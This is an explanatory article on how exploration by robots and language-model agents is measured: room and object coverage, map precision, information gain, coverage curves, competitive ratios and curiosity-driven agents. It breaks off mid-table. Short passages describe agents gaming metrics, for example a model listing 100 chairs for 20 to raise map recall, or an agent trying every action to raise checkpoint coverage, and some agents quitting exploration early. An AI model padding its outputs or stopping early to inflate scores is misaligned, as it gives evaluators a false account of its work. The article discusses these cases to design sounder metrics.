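For someone who has to search a building, rooms are a more natural unit than square metres. EMRD, the evacuation benchmark by La Malfa and colleagues, defines room coverage as

$$RC = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_{\text{entered}}|}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all rooms. The starting room counts as entered, so a robot that never moves already scores 20% in a building with 5 rooms. In a building with 20 rooms it would score 5%.

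The evaluator needs a plan that shows where each room begins and ends, and these boundaries are a matter of judgement if a kitchen opens onto a living room. The robot's own count isn't reliable. In a trial run where La Malfa and colleagues didn't tell the agent how many rooms there were, it counted rooms it re-entered as new. EMRD therefore calculates room coverage from the simulator's record of the robot's positions, not from what the model writes.

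Room coverage weights all rooms equally, whatever their size, and counts a room as fully covered as soon as the robot enters it. In the example, the robot could enter the fifth room and leave immediately, and its room coverage would rise from 80% to 100%. Its object coverage would stay at 45% if it saw no new object clearly on the way.

### Objects seen clearly

EMRD's object coverage is

$$OC = \frac{|\mathcal{V} \cap \mathcal{O}^{\star}|}{|\mathcal{O}^{\star}|}$$

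$\mathcal{O}^{\star}$ is the set of observable objects, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set the robot saw clearly. The robot has to turn around inside a room and approach small objects to earn this score.

An object belongs to $\mathcal{O}^{\star}$ if it would appear clearly in normal light from at least one camera position. La Malfa and colleagues checked every position the robot can reach with its own actions, and a grid of points 50 cm apart with the camera facing each of four directions. One home in their study contains 93 objects, but only 82 are observable.

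An object counts as seen clearly if it fills at least 200 pixels in a single image. EMRD's images are 512 by 512 pixels, so this is less than 0.1% of the image. The simulator records which object each pixel belongs to. The pixel count depends on the object's size, its distance and how much of it is hidden.

The researchers chose the threshold with a recognition test. They gave Qwen3-VL 32B, one of the vision-language models in the benchmark, 360 random robot views from 12 buildings and checked which of 1,351 objects it listed. Each object was the only one of its type in the image.

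| Pixels in the image | Recognised | Listed although outside the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 27% | 2% |
| 50–100 | 30% | 2% |
| 100–200 | 33% | 3% |
| 200–400 | 50% | 4% |
| 400–800 | 66% | 5% |
| 800–1,600 | 69% | 5% |
| 1,600–6,400 | 78% | 7% |
| Above 6,400 | 85% | 12% |

Recognition stays at about 30% up to 200 pixels and then rises, so the researchers set the threshold at 200 pixels. The last column shows how often the model listed an object that was in the room but not in the image. These rates are low, so guessing from the type of room explains only a small part of the recognition rates.

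An agent may still fail to recognise an object that counts as seen clearly. If all 18 objects in the example filled between 200 and 400 pixels, a model like the one in the test would recognise about 9 of them, or 22% of the 40. If they all filled more than 6,400 pixels, it would recognise about 15, or 38%. Object coverage is 45% in both cases. The threshold comes from a test of one model, and a model with sharper vision might recognise smaller objects.

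EMRD classes objects that appear in view but never reach 200 pixels as "glimpsed". The robot doesn't have to include them in its map, and it isn't penalised if it does.

In darkness or smoke, an object can fill 200 pixels and still be invisible, so EMRD adds a contrast test. In darkness, the object must stand out from a ring of surrounding pixels by at least five times the image noise. In smoke, at least 5% of the light from the object must reach the camera. La Malfa and colleagues checked the effect on 117 large objects in eight fixed views. In light as dim as emergency lighting, 104 still counted as visible, but only 30 did in smoke with a visibility of 2.5 metres. The denominator is still the set of objects observable in normal light, so a low score in thick smoke can mean that the robot searched badly or that the smoke hid the objects.

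### Checking what the agent recorded

A robot can raise its object coverage by pointing its camera at everything while recording nothing. EMRD therefore also scores the map that the model writes down. Map recall is the share of clearly seen objects that appear in the final map with the right type and in the right room. If $N$ is the number of correct entries,

$$MR = \frac{N}{|\mathcal{V}|}$$

Suppose the map in the example has 15 entries, 9 of which match objects the robot saw clearly. The robot saw 18 objects clearly, so map recall is 9/18, or 50%. The map includes only 9 of the 40 observable objects.

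A model can raise its recall by listing more objects than it saw, because some of its guesses will be right. In one trial run, a model listed 100 chairs in a clinic waiting room that had 20. If it had seen all 20 clearly, a list like this could give it perfect recall for chairs. Map precision exposes the padding:

$$MP = \frac{N}{N+F}$$

$F$ is the number of false entries, including invented objects, duplicates and objects in the wrong room. With 20 correct chair entries and 80 false ones, precision is 20%. In the example with 15 entries, 6 are false, so precision is 60%.

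### Choosing the denominator

The area score in the example is 70% because the evaluator divided by the area of the whole building. The evaluator could also reasonably leave out areas the robot can't see into, such as a locked storeroom of 5 square metres. Another reasonable choice is to divide by the area that an oracle, a reference agent that knows the true layout, sees in the same number of steps, which might be 90 square metres.

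| The evaluator divides by | Square metres | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole building | 100 | 70% |
| The part that the robot could reach or see | 95 | 74% |
| What the oracle saw | 90 | 78% |

Dividing the area a robot has explored by the area of the whole building shows how much remains unknown, whatever the reason. Excluding a locked storeroom that the robot can't enter gives a fairer measure of its performance, but the score no longer reflects that the storeroom is unexplored. That may matter to someone who has to know whether the building is empty.

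An oracle also accounts for the robot's budget. In a very large building, no robot can see everything in 500 steps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built three oracles, which travel along the true shortest paths between chosen targets. One goes to random locations, another to landmarks and another to objects. For each run and each measure, they divide the agent's result by the best result of the three:

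$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's result}}{\text{best oracle result on the same run}}$$

This lets them average over buildings of very different sizes. But if the budget is so short that the oracle sees only 50 square metres of the example building, a robot that sees 45 scores 90% with more than half of the floor unseen. A score of 100% also isn't necessarily the best possible, because the oracles follow shortest paths between their targets but don't always choose the best targets.

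La Malfa and colleagues use an oracle to check whether the step budget is large enough, rather than as a denominator. At each move, the oracle takes the action that reveals the most unseen objects for the effort. Within the budget, it saw between 95.8% and 100% of the observable objects, depending on the building and the starting point. Dividing by the lowest of these figures would raise the robot's 45% only to 47%. The researchers conclude that models miss rooms or objects in their benchmark because of the models' own choices, not because of the budget.

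### Counting the possibilities that remain

All the measures described so far count places and things. An observation can also be useful because it rules something out. For example, a robot that has seen an empty corridor knows that the missing first-aid kit isn't there. *Theory of Space*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures this as information gain.

Each object stands on one of $M$ possible positions on a grid. At the start, all positions are equally likely. After the agent has explored for a while, $C_i$ positions for object $i$ still fit everything it has observed. For $N$ objects, the score is

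$$\text{information gain} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\log_2 C_i}{\log_2 M}$$

The logarithm converts the number of possible positions into bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the object. For each object, $\log_2 C_i / \log_2 M$ is the share of the original uncertainty about its position that remains, and the score is 1 minus the average of these shares. The score is 0 if the agent has learned nothing and 1 if only one position remains for every object.

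To apply this to the example, divide the floor into 100 positions. Each of the 40 objects then starts with $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits of uncertainty, which makes 266 bits in total. The result depends on what the observations revealed:

- If they fix the positions of 18 objects and reveal nothing about the other 22, 146 bits remain and the score is 45%, the same as object coverage.
- If they narrow each of the 18 objects down only to 4 positions, 182 bits remain and the score is 31%.
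- If they fix the 18 positions and also rule out the 70 square metres of visible floor for the other 22 objects, each of these has 30 positions left. The remaining uncertainty is 108 bits, and the score is 59%.

The second case is typical of the benchmark's text version, where the agent receives rough descriptions, such as that a chair is near and to the front left. Such a description fits several positions, so the agent has to look from another place to narrow them down. In the image version, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler count, node coverage, because they consider images free of this ambiguity.

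The evaluator needs a grid of possible positions, exact rules for which observations fit which positions, and a complete list of objects, which is available for few real buildings. A standard algorithm, AC-3, then removes the positions that conflict with the observations.

The algorithm, not the agent, does this reasoning, so the score measures what the agent could have worked out rather than what it believes. An agent can look in the right directions, score 1 and still place half of the objects wrongly. Zhang and colleagues detect such errors by asking the agent to write out its map during exploration and comparing it with the true layout.

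### Counting facts discovered

Some of what an agent needs to know can't be seen at all. It may have to try a drawer to find out whether it opens. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, propose a measure that includes such facts, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC). For each environment, a program draws up a list of $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$, and the score is the share that the agent reaches during its exploration $\tau$:

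$$ECC(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

The checkpoints are locations, objects and affordances (actions the agent can perform on an object, such as opening or heating it). The program takes them from the simulation's internal state and removes duplicates and irrelevant items. A location counts when the agent receives its description, an object when it appears after the agent has examined or handled something, and an affordance when the agent successfully performs the action. The program can check all this by matching words because the environments consist entirely of text.

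Suppose the robot can open or switch on 15 things in the example building and tries 3 of them. If its 4 rooms and 18 objects also count as discovered, its ECC is (4 + 18 + 3)/(5 + 40 + 15), or 42%. This figure doesn't show that the robot entered most of the rooms but tried few of the actions. The room it missed accounts for only one of the 60 checkpoints, plus those for whatever is inside it.

Ye and colleagues put language models into three text environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and let them explore for up to 100 steps without a task. They then gave each model's findings to the same second model, Qwen3-4B, which had to solve tasks in those environments. The last column compares Qwen3-4B's success rate with and without the findings.

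| Explorer | Average ECC | Change in task success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks alone made both Qwen models explore less, because it rewarded them only for completing tasks. In one bedroom, a task-trained model stopped exploring after a single step, with an ECC of zero. Stopping early explains only part of the drop. In the household environment, the task-trained Qwen3-4B took more steps on average than the original model (35.5 versus 19.2) but still covered slightly less.

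The models in this comparison are small or date from 2025, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison before and after training is more informative because everything else about the model stays the same.

An agent could raise its ECC by trying every action on every object, since the program gives credit for a fact as soon as the right words appear, whether or not the agent remembers it. The change in task success is a check on this, because the second model benefits only from what the explorer wrote down. The findings of the weaker explorers in the table slightly lowered the second model's task success.

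This check matters more when developers train an agent on the measure. Ye and colleagues mixed one exploration run, with ECC as the reward, into every five task runs. A higher ECC would be expected after such training and wouldn't prove that the agent had learned anything useful. But Qwen3-4B's task success rate also rose, from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with the mixed training, and to 79.5% when the agent could explore before each task. The benefit depended on exploring long enough. In a separate test in the household environment, the findings from ten steps of exploration lowered the second model's success rate, even when they came from the agent that had learned to explore.

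## How is temporal efficiency measured?

A final coverage score doesn't show how long the agent took to reach it. To measure temporal efficiency, an evaluator records coverage at every step and plots it against steps or time as a coverage curve. Below, $C_t$ is the coverage after $t$ steps.

Suppose two agents explore the same building for 100 steps. Agent A's coverage rises at a constant rate to 80% by step 30, then more slowly to 90% by step 100. Agent B's coverage rises at a constant rate to 90% over all 100 steps.

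| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at step 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage at step 40 | 81% | 36% |
| Steps to reach 50% | 19 | 56 |
| Steps to reach 75% | 29 | 84 |
| Steps to reach 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Area under the curve | 71.5% | 45% |

Final coverage does not reflect this difference. If the battery fails at step 40, agent A will have seen more than twice as much of the building.

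### Scores from the coverage curve

Coverage at a fixed step and time to a fixed coverage each describe one point on the curve, so the result depends on which point the evaluator chooses. The two agents' coverage differs widely at step 40 but is equal at step 100. Their times to reach 75% coverage also differ widely, but their times to reach 90% are equal.

The area under the curve uses every step. For a run of $T$ steps, it is

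$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T C_t\,dt$$

Agent A's area is a triangle up to step 30 and a strip with an average height of 85% after that, so its score is (½ × 30 × 80 + 70 × 85)/100 = 71.5%. Agent B's area is a single triangle, which gives a score of 45%. The score is the average coverage over the run, which is also the expected coverage if something interrupts the mission at a random moment.

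The same number measures how long places stay unseen on average. If places the agent never finds count as 100 steps, the average is 28.5 steps for agent A and 55 steps for agent B.

Scores for runs of different lengths aren't comparable. If both agents stood still at 90% coverage for another 100 steps, their scores would rise to 81% and 67.5%, and the gap would halve. Stopping early also barely lowers the score. If agent A stopped at step 30, its curve would stay flat at 80% and its score would be 68%, only 3.5 points lower, although it would leave twice as much of the building unseen.

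An agent with a smaller area under its coverage curve can still be the better choice. Agent A gains only 10 percentage points of coverage in its last 70 steps, while agent B gains 63. If both continued at their final rates, agent B would reach 99% by step 110 and agent A 91%. Someone who needs the whole building searched and can wait might prefer agent B.

### Steps, metres and information

The distance a robot can cover in one step varies between benchmarks. In the test by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a step moves the robot 25 cm at most, while in EMRD, the evacuation benchmark, one step can take it across a room. Step counts from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

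Distance is a standard unit, and an evaluator can divide coverage by metres travelled. But turning on the spot adds steps without adding distance, so a robot that scans every room thoroughly looks efficient when measured by metres and slow when measured by steps.

Efficiency measured by time can also differ from efficiency measured by distance. *WOLF* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs that explore with a drone and a laser scanner. In a simulated garage, two of the older programs, FUEL and EPIC, flew about 3 km and covered 97% to 98% of the surfaces. Their coverage per metre was nearly the same, but FUEL took 2,025 seconds and EPIC took 944, because EPIC flew about twice as fast.

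A worse flaw of coverage per metre is that it favours short runs, because coverage is usually easiest to gain in the first metres. In a simulated tunnel, a program called FALCON covered 16.6% of the surfaces in 579 metres, or 2.9 percentage points per 100 metres. WOLF, the researchers' own program, covered 98.4% in 5,779 metres, or 1.7 percentage points per 100 metres. FALCON therefore scores as more efficient, even though it missed five sixths of the surfaces. The ratio is informative only when the programs reach similar coverage.

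Evaluators can also measure how much each action reduces uncertainty. If $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the information gain after $t$ steps, as defined for *Theory of Space*, then step $t$ contributes $\mathcal{E}_t - \mathcal{E}_{t-1}$. In the earlier example with 40 objects and 266 bits of uncertainty, a look from a second viewpoint that halves the number of possible positions for ten objects gains 10 bits, or about 4% of the total. Area coverage would not increase if the robot saw no new floor.

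Zhang and colleagues plotted this gain over time for several models. GPT-5.2 gained a lot of information in its early steps but then slowed down, and it finished with less than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had also planned to weight actions differently, counting 1 for looking and 2 for querying an object's exact coordinates. The models rarely queried coordinates, so the researchers counted steps instead.

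### Runs that never reach the target

Time to 90% coverage is undefined for runs that never reach 90%. Excluding those runs would overstate the efficiency of an agent that succeeds only in easy buildings, so evaluators need a rule for handling them.

One way to score an unfinished run is to record the maximum time. In *DREAM*, Wu, Modi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to steer an underwater robot through ten simulated oyster reefs and five shipwrecks, and recorded a time of 200 steps for any run still unfinished at that point. DREAM gives the model a map of what the robot has seen and a detailed prompt on how to reason about the next move. The researchers compared DREAM with GPT-5 on a simpler prompt and, on the reefs, with an older navigation program called UIVNav.

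| Site | Method | Average steps | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster reefs | DREAM | 137.3 | 98.3% |
| Oyster reefs | GPT-5, simpler prompt | 179.7 | 90.6% |
| Oyster reefs | UIVNav | 200 | 55.5% |
| Shipwrecks | DREAM | 145 | 100% |
| Shipwrecks | GPT-5, simpler prompt | 200 | 60.2% |

An average of exactly 200 steps means that no run finished before the limit, so the true completion time is unknown. UIVNav might have needed 300 steps, or it might never have finished. The abstract reports that DREAM saves 31.5% over UIVNav "with the same amount of oysters", while the results section reports 26%. The averages give a saving of 31%, but DREAM had found 98% of the oysters and UIVNav only 55%. Because UIVNav never completed a reef within the limit, these percentages don't measure how much faster DREAM completes one.

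When runs are capped at a maximum number of steps, the median completion time is more reliable than the average. Suppose the cap is 200 steps, three runs finish after 100, 120 and 140 steps, and two are unfinished at the cap. Counting the unfinished runs as 200 steps gives an average of 152, but it would be higher if those runs had continued. The median is 140 however long they would have taken. It stays reliable as long as more than half of the runs finish, so evaluators should also report the share of finished runs.

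Tian and colleagues instead report the time at which each program ended, but they mark every program whose average coverage is below 95% and warn that its time is not a completion time. Their tunnel results, which had a time limit of 2,400 seconds, show why this warning is necessary.

| Program | Average time | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 463 s | 16.6% |
| EPIC | 719 s | 42.1% |
| WOLF | 1,863 s | 98.4% |
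| FUEL | 2,400 s | 59.7% |

WOLF was the only program that came close to covering the tunnel, so FALCON's time, a quarter of WOLF's, does not mean that it explored four times as fast.

The 95% rule is still rather coarse because it applies to averages. In another environment, a set of connected rooms called KTH, FUEL averaged 94.3% and received the mark, although its best run reached 97%. Programs that pass the threshold can also finish with different coverage. WOLF finished KTH in 8.5% less time than EPIC, but covered 98.3% compared with EPIC's 98.6%. If the last fraction of a percent is slow to find, WOLF may have saved some of that time by missing it. Comparing when each program first reached 95% would avoid this problem.

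### Stopping and the step budget

An agent that chooses when to stop can save time by leaving work undone. EMRD therefore includes two measures of stopping alongside room coverage. If the run ends at step $T_e$ and $H$ is the budget of ten steps per room, the share of steps used is

$$SU = \frac{T_e}{H}$$

The second measure, early stop, is 1 if the agent chose to end the run with a room unvisited and $T_e \le H - 3$, and 0 otherwise. It uses a three-step margin because the program tells the model to finish when three or fewer actions remain. In a building with five rooms, step 47 is the last step at which stopping with a room unvisited counts as an early stop.

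La Malfa and colleagues interpret the number of steps used together with room coverage. When coverage is low, few steps mean the agent gave up too soon, and many steps mean it wasted them. The meaning is less clear-cut when coverage is high, whether the agent used few steps or many. The examples are averages from their normal test conditions.

| Rooms entered | Steps used | Probable explanation | Example |
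|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | The agent gave up too soon | Qwen3-VL 235B with a notepad: 51% of rooms, 37% of steps |
| Few | Many | The agent wasted steps | Mistral Small with a notepad: 41% of rooms, 95% of steps |
| Most | Few | The agent found the rooms quickly, but may not have looked around inside them | Gemini 4 Argon without a notepad: 100% of rooms, 57% of steps |
| Most | Many | The agent was thorough or slow | GPT-6 Sol without a notepad: 93% of rooms, 77% of steps |

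A higher step limit wouldn't help Qwen3-VL 235B, which almost always ended its runs before reaching the limit. Mistral Small stopped early in only 1% of its runs, so more steps might get it into more rooms, but at its rate of progress it would need many more steps.

Wasted steps can have several causes. La Malfa and colleagues mention revisiting rooms, but a failed move also uses a step, as does an answer that the program can't read. When Qwen3-VL 8B had a notepad, 45% of its attempted moves failed. InternVL3.5 used about 15% of its steps on unreadable answers. EMRD reports failed moves separately, which helps distinguish these causes.

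The early-stop measure considers only rooms, not the objects in them. Without a notepad, Gemini 4 Argon entered every room and had an early-stop rate of zero. Yet it ended its runs with 43% of the steps unused, on average, and had not clearly seen 19% of the observable objects. Many of these runs would count as early stops if the measure included objects.

All of this assumes that the budget is large enough. Besides running their oracle, La Malfa and colleagues calculated how many steps an agent that knew the building would need to enter every room and look in all four directions in each. The agent would need 40% to 65% of the budget, depending on the building and the starting room, with a median of 52%. In a building with five rooms, that is between 20 and about 33 of the 50 steps. The budget is therefore at least 1.54 times what this agent needs.

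### What an explorer loses by not having a map

The check leaves a gap, because a real explorer doesn't know the building. It will enter dead ends and choose the wrong side of an obstacle, and even a perfect strategy can't avoid every such mistake. Computer scientists measure this loss with the competitive ratio:

$$\rho = \max_{E}\ \frac{\text{length of the explorer's path in } E}{\text{length of the shortest path for an agent with a map of } E}$$

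$E$ is an environment together with a starting point. The agent with the map and the agent without it both have to see the whole environment, and usually have to return to the start. Even the agent with the map has to walk the whole route, as if to check that the map is correct. An agent using a strategy with a ratio of 3 never walks more than three times as far as necessary, whatever the building's layout.

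The classic paper on this subject, *How to learn an unknown environment I* (Deng, Kameda and Papadimitriou, 1998), considers a robot that must see all of an unknown room with obstacles in it. The paper proves that no strategy has a bounded ratio if the obstacles can be arbitrary. For any strategy and any multiple, some room will force the robot to exceed that multiple.

A case with one obstacle shows where the loss comes from. *Online Exploration of Polygons with Holes* (Georges, Hoffmann and Kriegel, 2012) gives the robot perfect vision in all directions, so poor sensors don't cause the loss. The robot stands at one end of a long, thin obstacle and has to look behind a corner further along. Passing the obstacle on the right, it has to walk 1 unit to see behind the corner. A shorter walk on the left might be enough, but the robot can't tell. It may try the left side for a distance $\alpha$,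 fail to see behind the corner, and then come back and take the right side.

- The view from the right may reveal everything. The robot has then walked $2\alpha + 2$ in total, including the way back, while an agent with a map would have walked 2. The ratio is $\alpha + 1$.
- The view from the right may instead reveal a second corner, and the robot can look behind that one only from the left, just beyond the point where it turned round. It has to go back, so it walks $4\alpha + 2$. An agent with a map would have gone left at once and walked $2\alpha$. The ratio is $2 + 1/\alpha$.

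If the robot goes further on its first attempt, the first case gets worse, and if it turns round sooner, the second case gets worse. The best compromise makes both ratios equal to 2.618, at $\alpha \approx 1.618$. With any fixed strategy, a single obstacle can therefore make the robot walk at least 2.6 times as far as necessary.

*Exploring Unknown Environments with Obstacles* (2002) proves that with $n$ rectangular obstacles, the unavoidable ratio grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, even if the robot makes some choices at random. Quadrupling the number of obstacles can therefore double the ratio.

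The loss is smaller if the robot only has to visit the cells of a grid. It can use depth-first search, moving to unvisited cells while it can and backtracking when there are none nearby. *Exploring Grid Polygons Online* (2010) shows that this takes at most $2C - 2$ steps for $C$ cells. Even a robot with a map needs at least $C$ steps, so the ratio is at most 2, and no strategy can guarantee a lower one when there are obstacles. Without obstacles, the best possible ratio is still unknown. *Simple grid polygon online exploration revisited* (Brock, Brückmann and colleagues, 2024) identifies an error in a published strategy that was supposed to achieve 7/6, and proves that no strategy can guarantee a ratio below 13/11, or about 18% more steps than necessary.

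Researchers know less about networks of places joined by paths of different lengths. *A lower bound of 4 for online graph exploration* (2026) raises the lower bound on the ratio from 10/3 to 4, but it is still unknown whether any strategy can guarantee a fixed ratio.

These results mean that a budget of 1.54 times what a well-informed agent needs would not be enough for every explorer in every building. But they describe worst cases, in environments designed to mislead the robot, and EMRD's buildings have only four to six rooms. The benchmark's own results are better evidence. Gemini 4 Argon entered every room without a map, using 57% of its steps on average, so the budget is large enough for an explorer to find all the rooms.

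The competitive ratio also does not depend on the order in which an agent sees things. Agents A and B from the first example could have the same ratio if they walked equally far, even though one of them saw most of the building in the first 30 steps.

### Training time and computing time

"Efficient" can also describe how little training an agent needs, which none of the scores above measure. Before WOLF's first test flight, Tian and colleagues spent 60 hours on two graphics processors training its prediction model on 10,000 recorded flights through 33 environments. In the garage, WOLF finished about 103 seconds sooner than EPIC. At that rate, WOLF would need about 2,100 flights to save as much time as the training took. The training time hardly matters to a rescue team, because the training happens before the emergency, but it might matter to a company that has to retrain the model for each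 new type of site.

WOLF's faster times in the garage and KTH are also weaker evidence of efficiency because both environments were in its training data. The tunnel was new to WOLF, but no other program covered 95% of it, so there are no completion times to compare. The experiments show that WOLF can cover an unfamiliar place far more completely than the other programs, but not that it explores one faster.

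A step count leaves out computing time, the time an agent takes to decide, which is also part of the mission. WOLF's predictions took 20 to 31 milliseconds in the simulations, and its route planning on a real drone took 260 milliseconds on average. Vision-language models are much slower, so Wu and colleagues let GPT-5 choose only the general moves and left the fine control to a simpler program. If each answer took five seconds, DREAM's 137 steps on an oyster reef would include more than eleven minutes of waiting, and a program that needed twice as many steps but decided almost instantly could finish first.

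## Do curious agents cover realistic buildings well?

In a 2020 comparison, a curious agent covered scanned buildings worse than agents with any of three other intrinsic rewards. By 2026, another curious agent, using only a colour camera, covered similar buildings about as well as the best map-based agent in the same test. The two tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but experiments on memory help explain why the later agent succeeded.

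### Four rewards in the same agent

In the 2020 comparison, Ramakrishnan and colleagues varied the reward and kept the agent's design the same. All the agents had a recurrent network and an occupancy map made from depth images. Each agent first learned to copy an oracle's routes, then continued training with curiosity, novelty, coverage or reconstruction as its reward.

The large buildings described earlier come from a collection of scans called Matterport3D. The researchers also used the Active Vision Dataset, which contains scans of 15 homes and offices that are much smaller and more cluttered, with an average of 9.7 square metres of open floor.

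The scores below are for Matterport3D and show the area each agent saw as a share of what the best oracle saw in the same run. The imitation agent only learned to copy an oracle. For the last column, the researchers replaced the agent's own map with an error-free one from the simulator.

| Agent | Area seen, own map | Area seen, error-free map |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Imitation | 45.2% | 38.6% |
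| Reconstruction | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Coverage | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| Frontier exploration | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Novelty | 62.2% | 59.9% |

The curious agent saw about half as much as the novelty agent. It also saw less than the imitation agent, although both had started by copying an oracle. Training with curiosity seems to have undone part of what the agent had learned. However, the researchers report only the best of three imitation agents, so the curious agent may have started below 45.2%.

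Curiosity also came last in the small homes, but there the coverage reward did best. It suits cluttered rooms, where a well-chosen viewpoint reveals much more than a poor one. Viewpoint matters less in large open rooms, and the novelty reward has an advantage there because the agent keeps earning it while crossing familiar areas. In one large building, only the novelty agent got through a narrow corridor and explored both sides.

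The novelty agent also had better information during training. Its reward came from the simulator's record of where it had been, while the curious agent's reward depended on what its own network could predict.

Frontier exploration, which needs no training, beat agents using three of the four intrinsic rewards. With an error-free map, it would have beaten all four easily. Errors in its map reduced the area it saw by almost a quarter. These errors came from defects in the scans, noisy depth readings and wrong guesses about which surfaces the robot could cross. In large buildings, the robot sometimes got stuck at a defect. The agents with intrinsic rewards saw about the same area with or without map errors.

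Frontier exploration is also sensitive to errors in the robot's estimate of its own movement. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added random errors proportional to the size of each movement. At 15% noise, the estimate for a 25 cm step is off by at most 3.75 cm, but the errors add up over 500 steps and distort the map. Frontier exploration deteriorated quickly as the noise increased, and at high noise levels the trained agents did better than it did.

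### Why did curiosity come last?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that partial observability is the problem and think better memory might help. This fits their finding that the agent learned nothing useful in the large buildings when they based the curiosity reward on image features alone instead of the recurrent network's state.

Limited training may also have contributed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues think that training in many copies of an environment at once, as Burda and colleagues did, is critical for curiosity, but this was impractical with large 3D scans.

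Experiments in much simpler environments suggest that a partial view alone doesn't make curiosity fail. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in four small grid worlds, some of which required finding a key or opening doors. The agents saw only part of the grid at a time, as a code describing the contents of the visible cells in one version and as a colour image in the other.

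With the codes, a reward for rarely visited states worked best. Curiosity also solved the tasks reliably but needed more training. With images, both rewards did badly in every grid world except an empty room. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning which details of an image matter.

The agent's view was partial in both versions, so partial observability can't explain the difference between them. But the study had no version where the agent saw the whole grid, so it doesn't show how much a partial view hinders exploration. A forward model also needs to store far less information for a small grid than for an office building.

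### A curious agent that remembers the building

*Remember to be Curious* tested the effect of memory in scanned buildings. Its forward model is a lasting 3D reconstruction. When the 2017 forward model was used instead, the agent spun in place or got stuck.

This happened with both a recurrent policy and the paper's own attention-based policy, so better memory in the policy didn't solve the problem. Adding the reconstruction helped agents with a recurrent policy, although those with the attention-based policy explored even better. These results support the 2020 suspicion that curiosity needs more memory, and show that the forward model needs it as well as the policy.

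The researchers trained their agent in 800 scanned buildings from the HM3D collection, with curiosity as its only reward. They tested it in 100 other HM3D buildings, starting it from two places in each, and in 86 buildings from the Gibson collection. A run lasted 1,024 steps, and each step moved the agent 25 cm or turned it by 15 degrees.

They compared it with two map-based methods from 2020, Active Neural SLAM and Occupancy Anticipation. In both, one part of the system, trained with a coverage reward, picks a destination on a map, and another part plans the route. Active Neural SLAM maps the area in the camera's view. Occupancy Anticipation also predicts parts of the map that are still out of view. Each method has versions with and without a depth camera.

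The scores are completeness, the share of the reachable surfaces that the agent saw.

| Agent | HM3D, 256 steps | HM3D, 512 steps | HM3D, 1,024 steps | Gibson, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Neural SLAM, colour | 45.3% | 54.7% | 65.4% | 73.1% |
| Active Neural SLAM, depth | 51.0% | 61.5% | 69.7% | 79.9% |
| Occupancy Anticipation, colour | 47.7% | 58.3% | 68.9% | 77.9% |
| Occupancy Anticipation, colour and depth | 52.7% | 64.9% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
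| Curious agent, colour | 56.5% | 66.7% | 74.9% | 82.4% |

After 1,024 steps in HM3D, the curious agent was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of the best map-based agent. The paper gives no error bars, so this is best read as a tie. Its lead was 3.8 points after 256 steps, which suggests it covered the buildings faster at first. Among the agents with only a colour camera, it was six points ahead at the end.

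Map-based agents without a depth camera sometimes got trapped because of errors in their maps. Active Neural SLAM, a map-based agent, spent too long on nearby details when it had a depth camera and didn't get far enough. The curious agent looked for doorways and returned to junctions to try another branch without being programmed to.

The comparison may favour the curious agent in two ways. The researchers designed the curious agent for this test, but ran the other methods with default settings. The score also counts walls and furniture, while the map-based agents had learned to uncover a floor map.

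A completeness of 75% leaves a quarter of the reachable surfaces unseen. The researchers didn't test an oracle, so it's unclear how much an agent could have seen in 1,024 steps.

### What the agent needs, and where else it works

After training, the curious agent needs only a colour camera, but during training its reward depends on depth images and exact positions. A robot learning in a real building would have to measure both.

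The method also relies on a static scene, and nothing in the test buildings moved. The agent, a simulated drone, moved exactly as commanded unless it hit something. Its policy doesn't use a position estimate, so it might handle imprecise movement better than a map-based robot, but the researchers didn't test this.

In a test of places unlike its training buildings, the agent explored two AI-generated worlds, a hobbit village and a spaceship, without further training. It found doors, followed corridors, and collided only two or three times in 256 steps. Two worlds are too few to estimate how often the agent would succeed in other unfamiliar places.

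Exploration practice also helped the agent learn other tasks, such as finding apples in a building. The curious agent explored for 110 million steps, then trained on the apple task for 8 million. It found more apples than an identical network that had trained only on the apple task for all 118 million steps. Its advantage was larger when the training buildings contained fewer apples. When apples are scarce, an agent that searches only one room rarely finds a reward to learn from.

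The curious agent was also better at finding the place where a given photo was taken. Both results show that its exploration was useful for more than raising a completeness score.

### A map-based method trained on more buildings

*Remember to be Curious* leaves out a newer map-based method. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *GLEAM* (2025), trained a simulated drone in 1,024 indoor scenes and tested it in 128 others. The drone has a depth camera and knows its exact position. It uses a map that marks each cell as free, occupied, unknown or a frontier, and repeats these steps:

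1. The policy picks a destination, which can be far away, and a direction to face.
2. A path planner checks on the map whether the drone can get there.
3. The drone goes to the destination and takes a new depth image.
4. The program updates the map.

The run ends after 50 destinations. During training, the reward is the increase in coverage, with a penalty for collisions. Chen and colleagues also retrained the two older map-based methods on the same 1,024 scenes.

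| Method | All 128 scenes | Synthetic scenes | Real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Neural SLAM | 48.9% | 54.3% | 37.7% |
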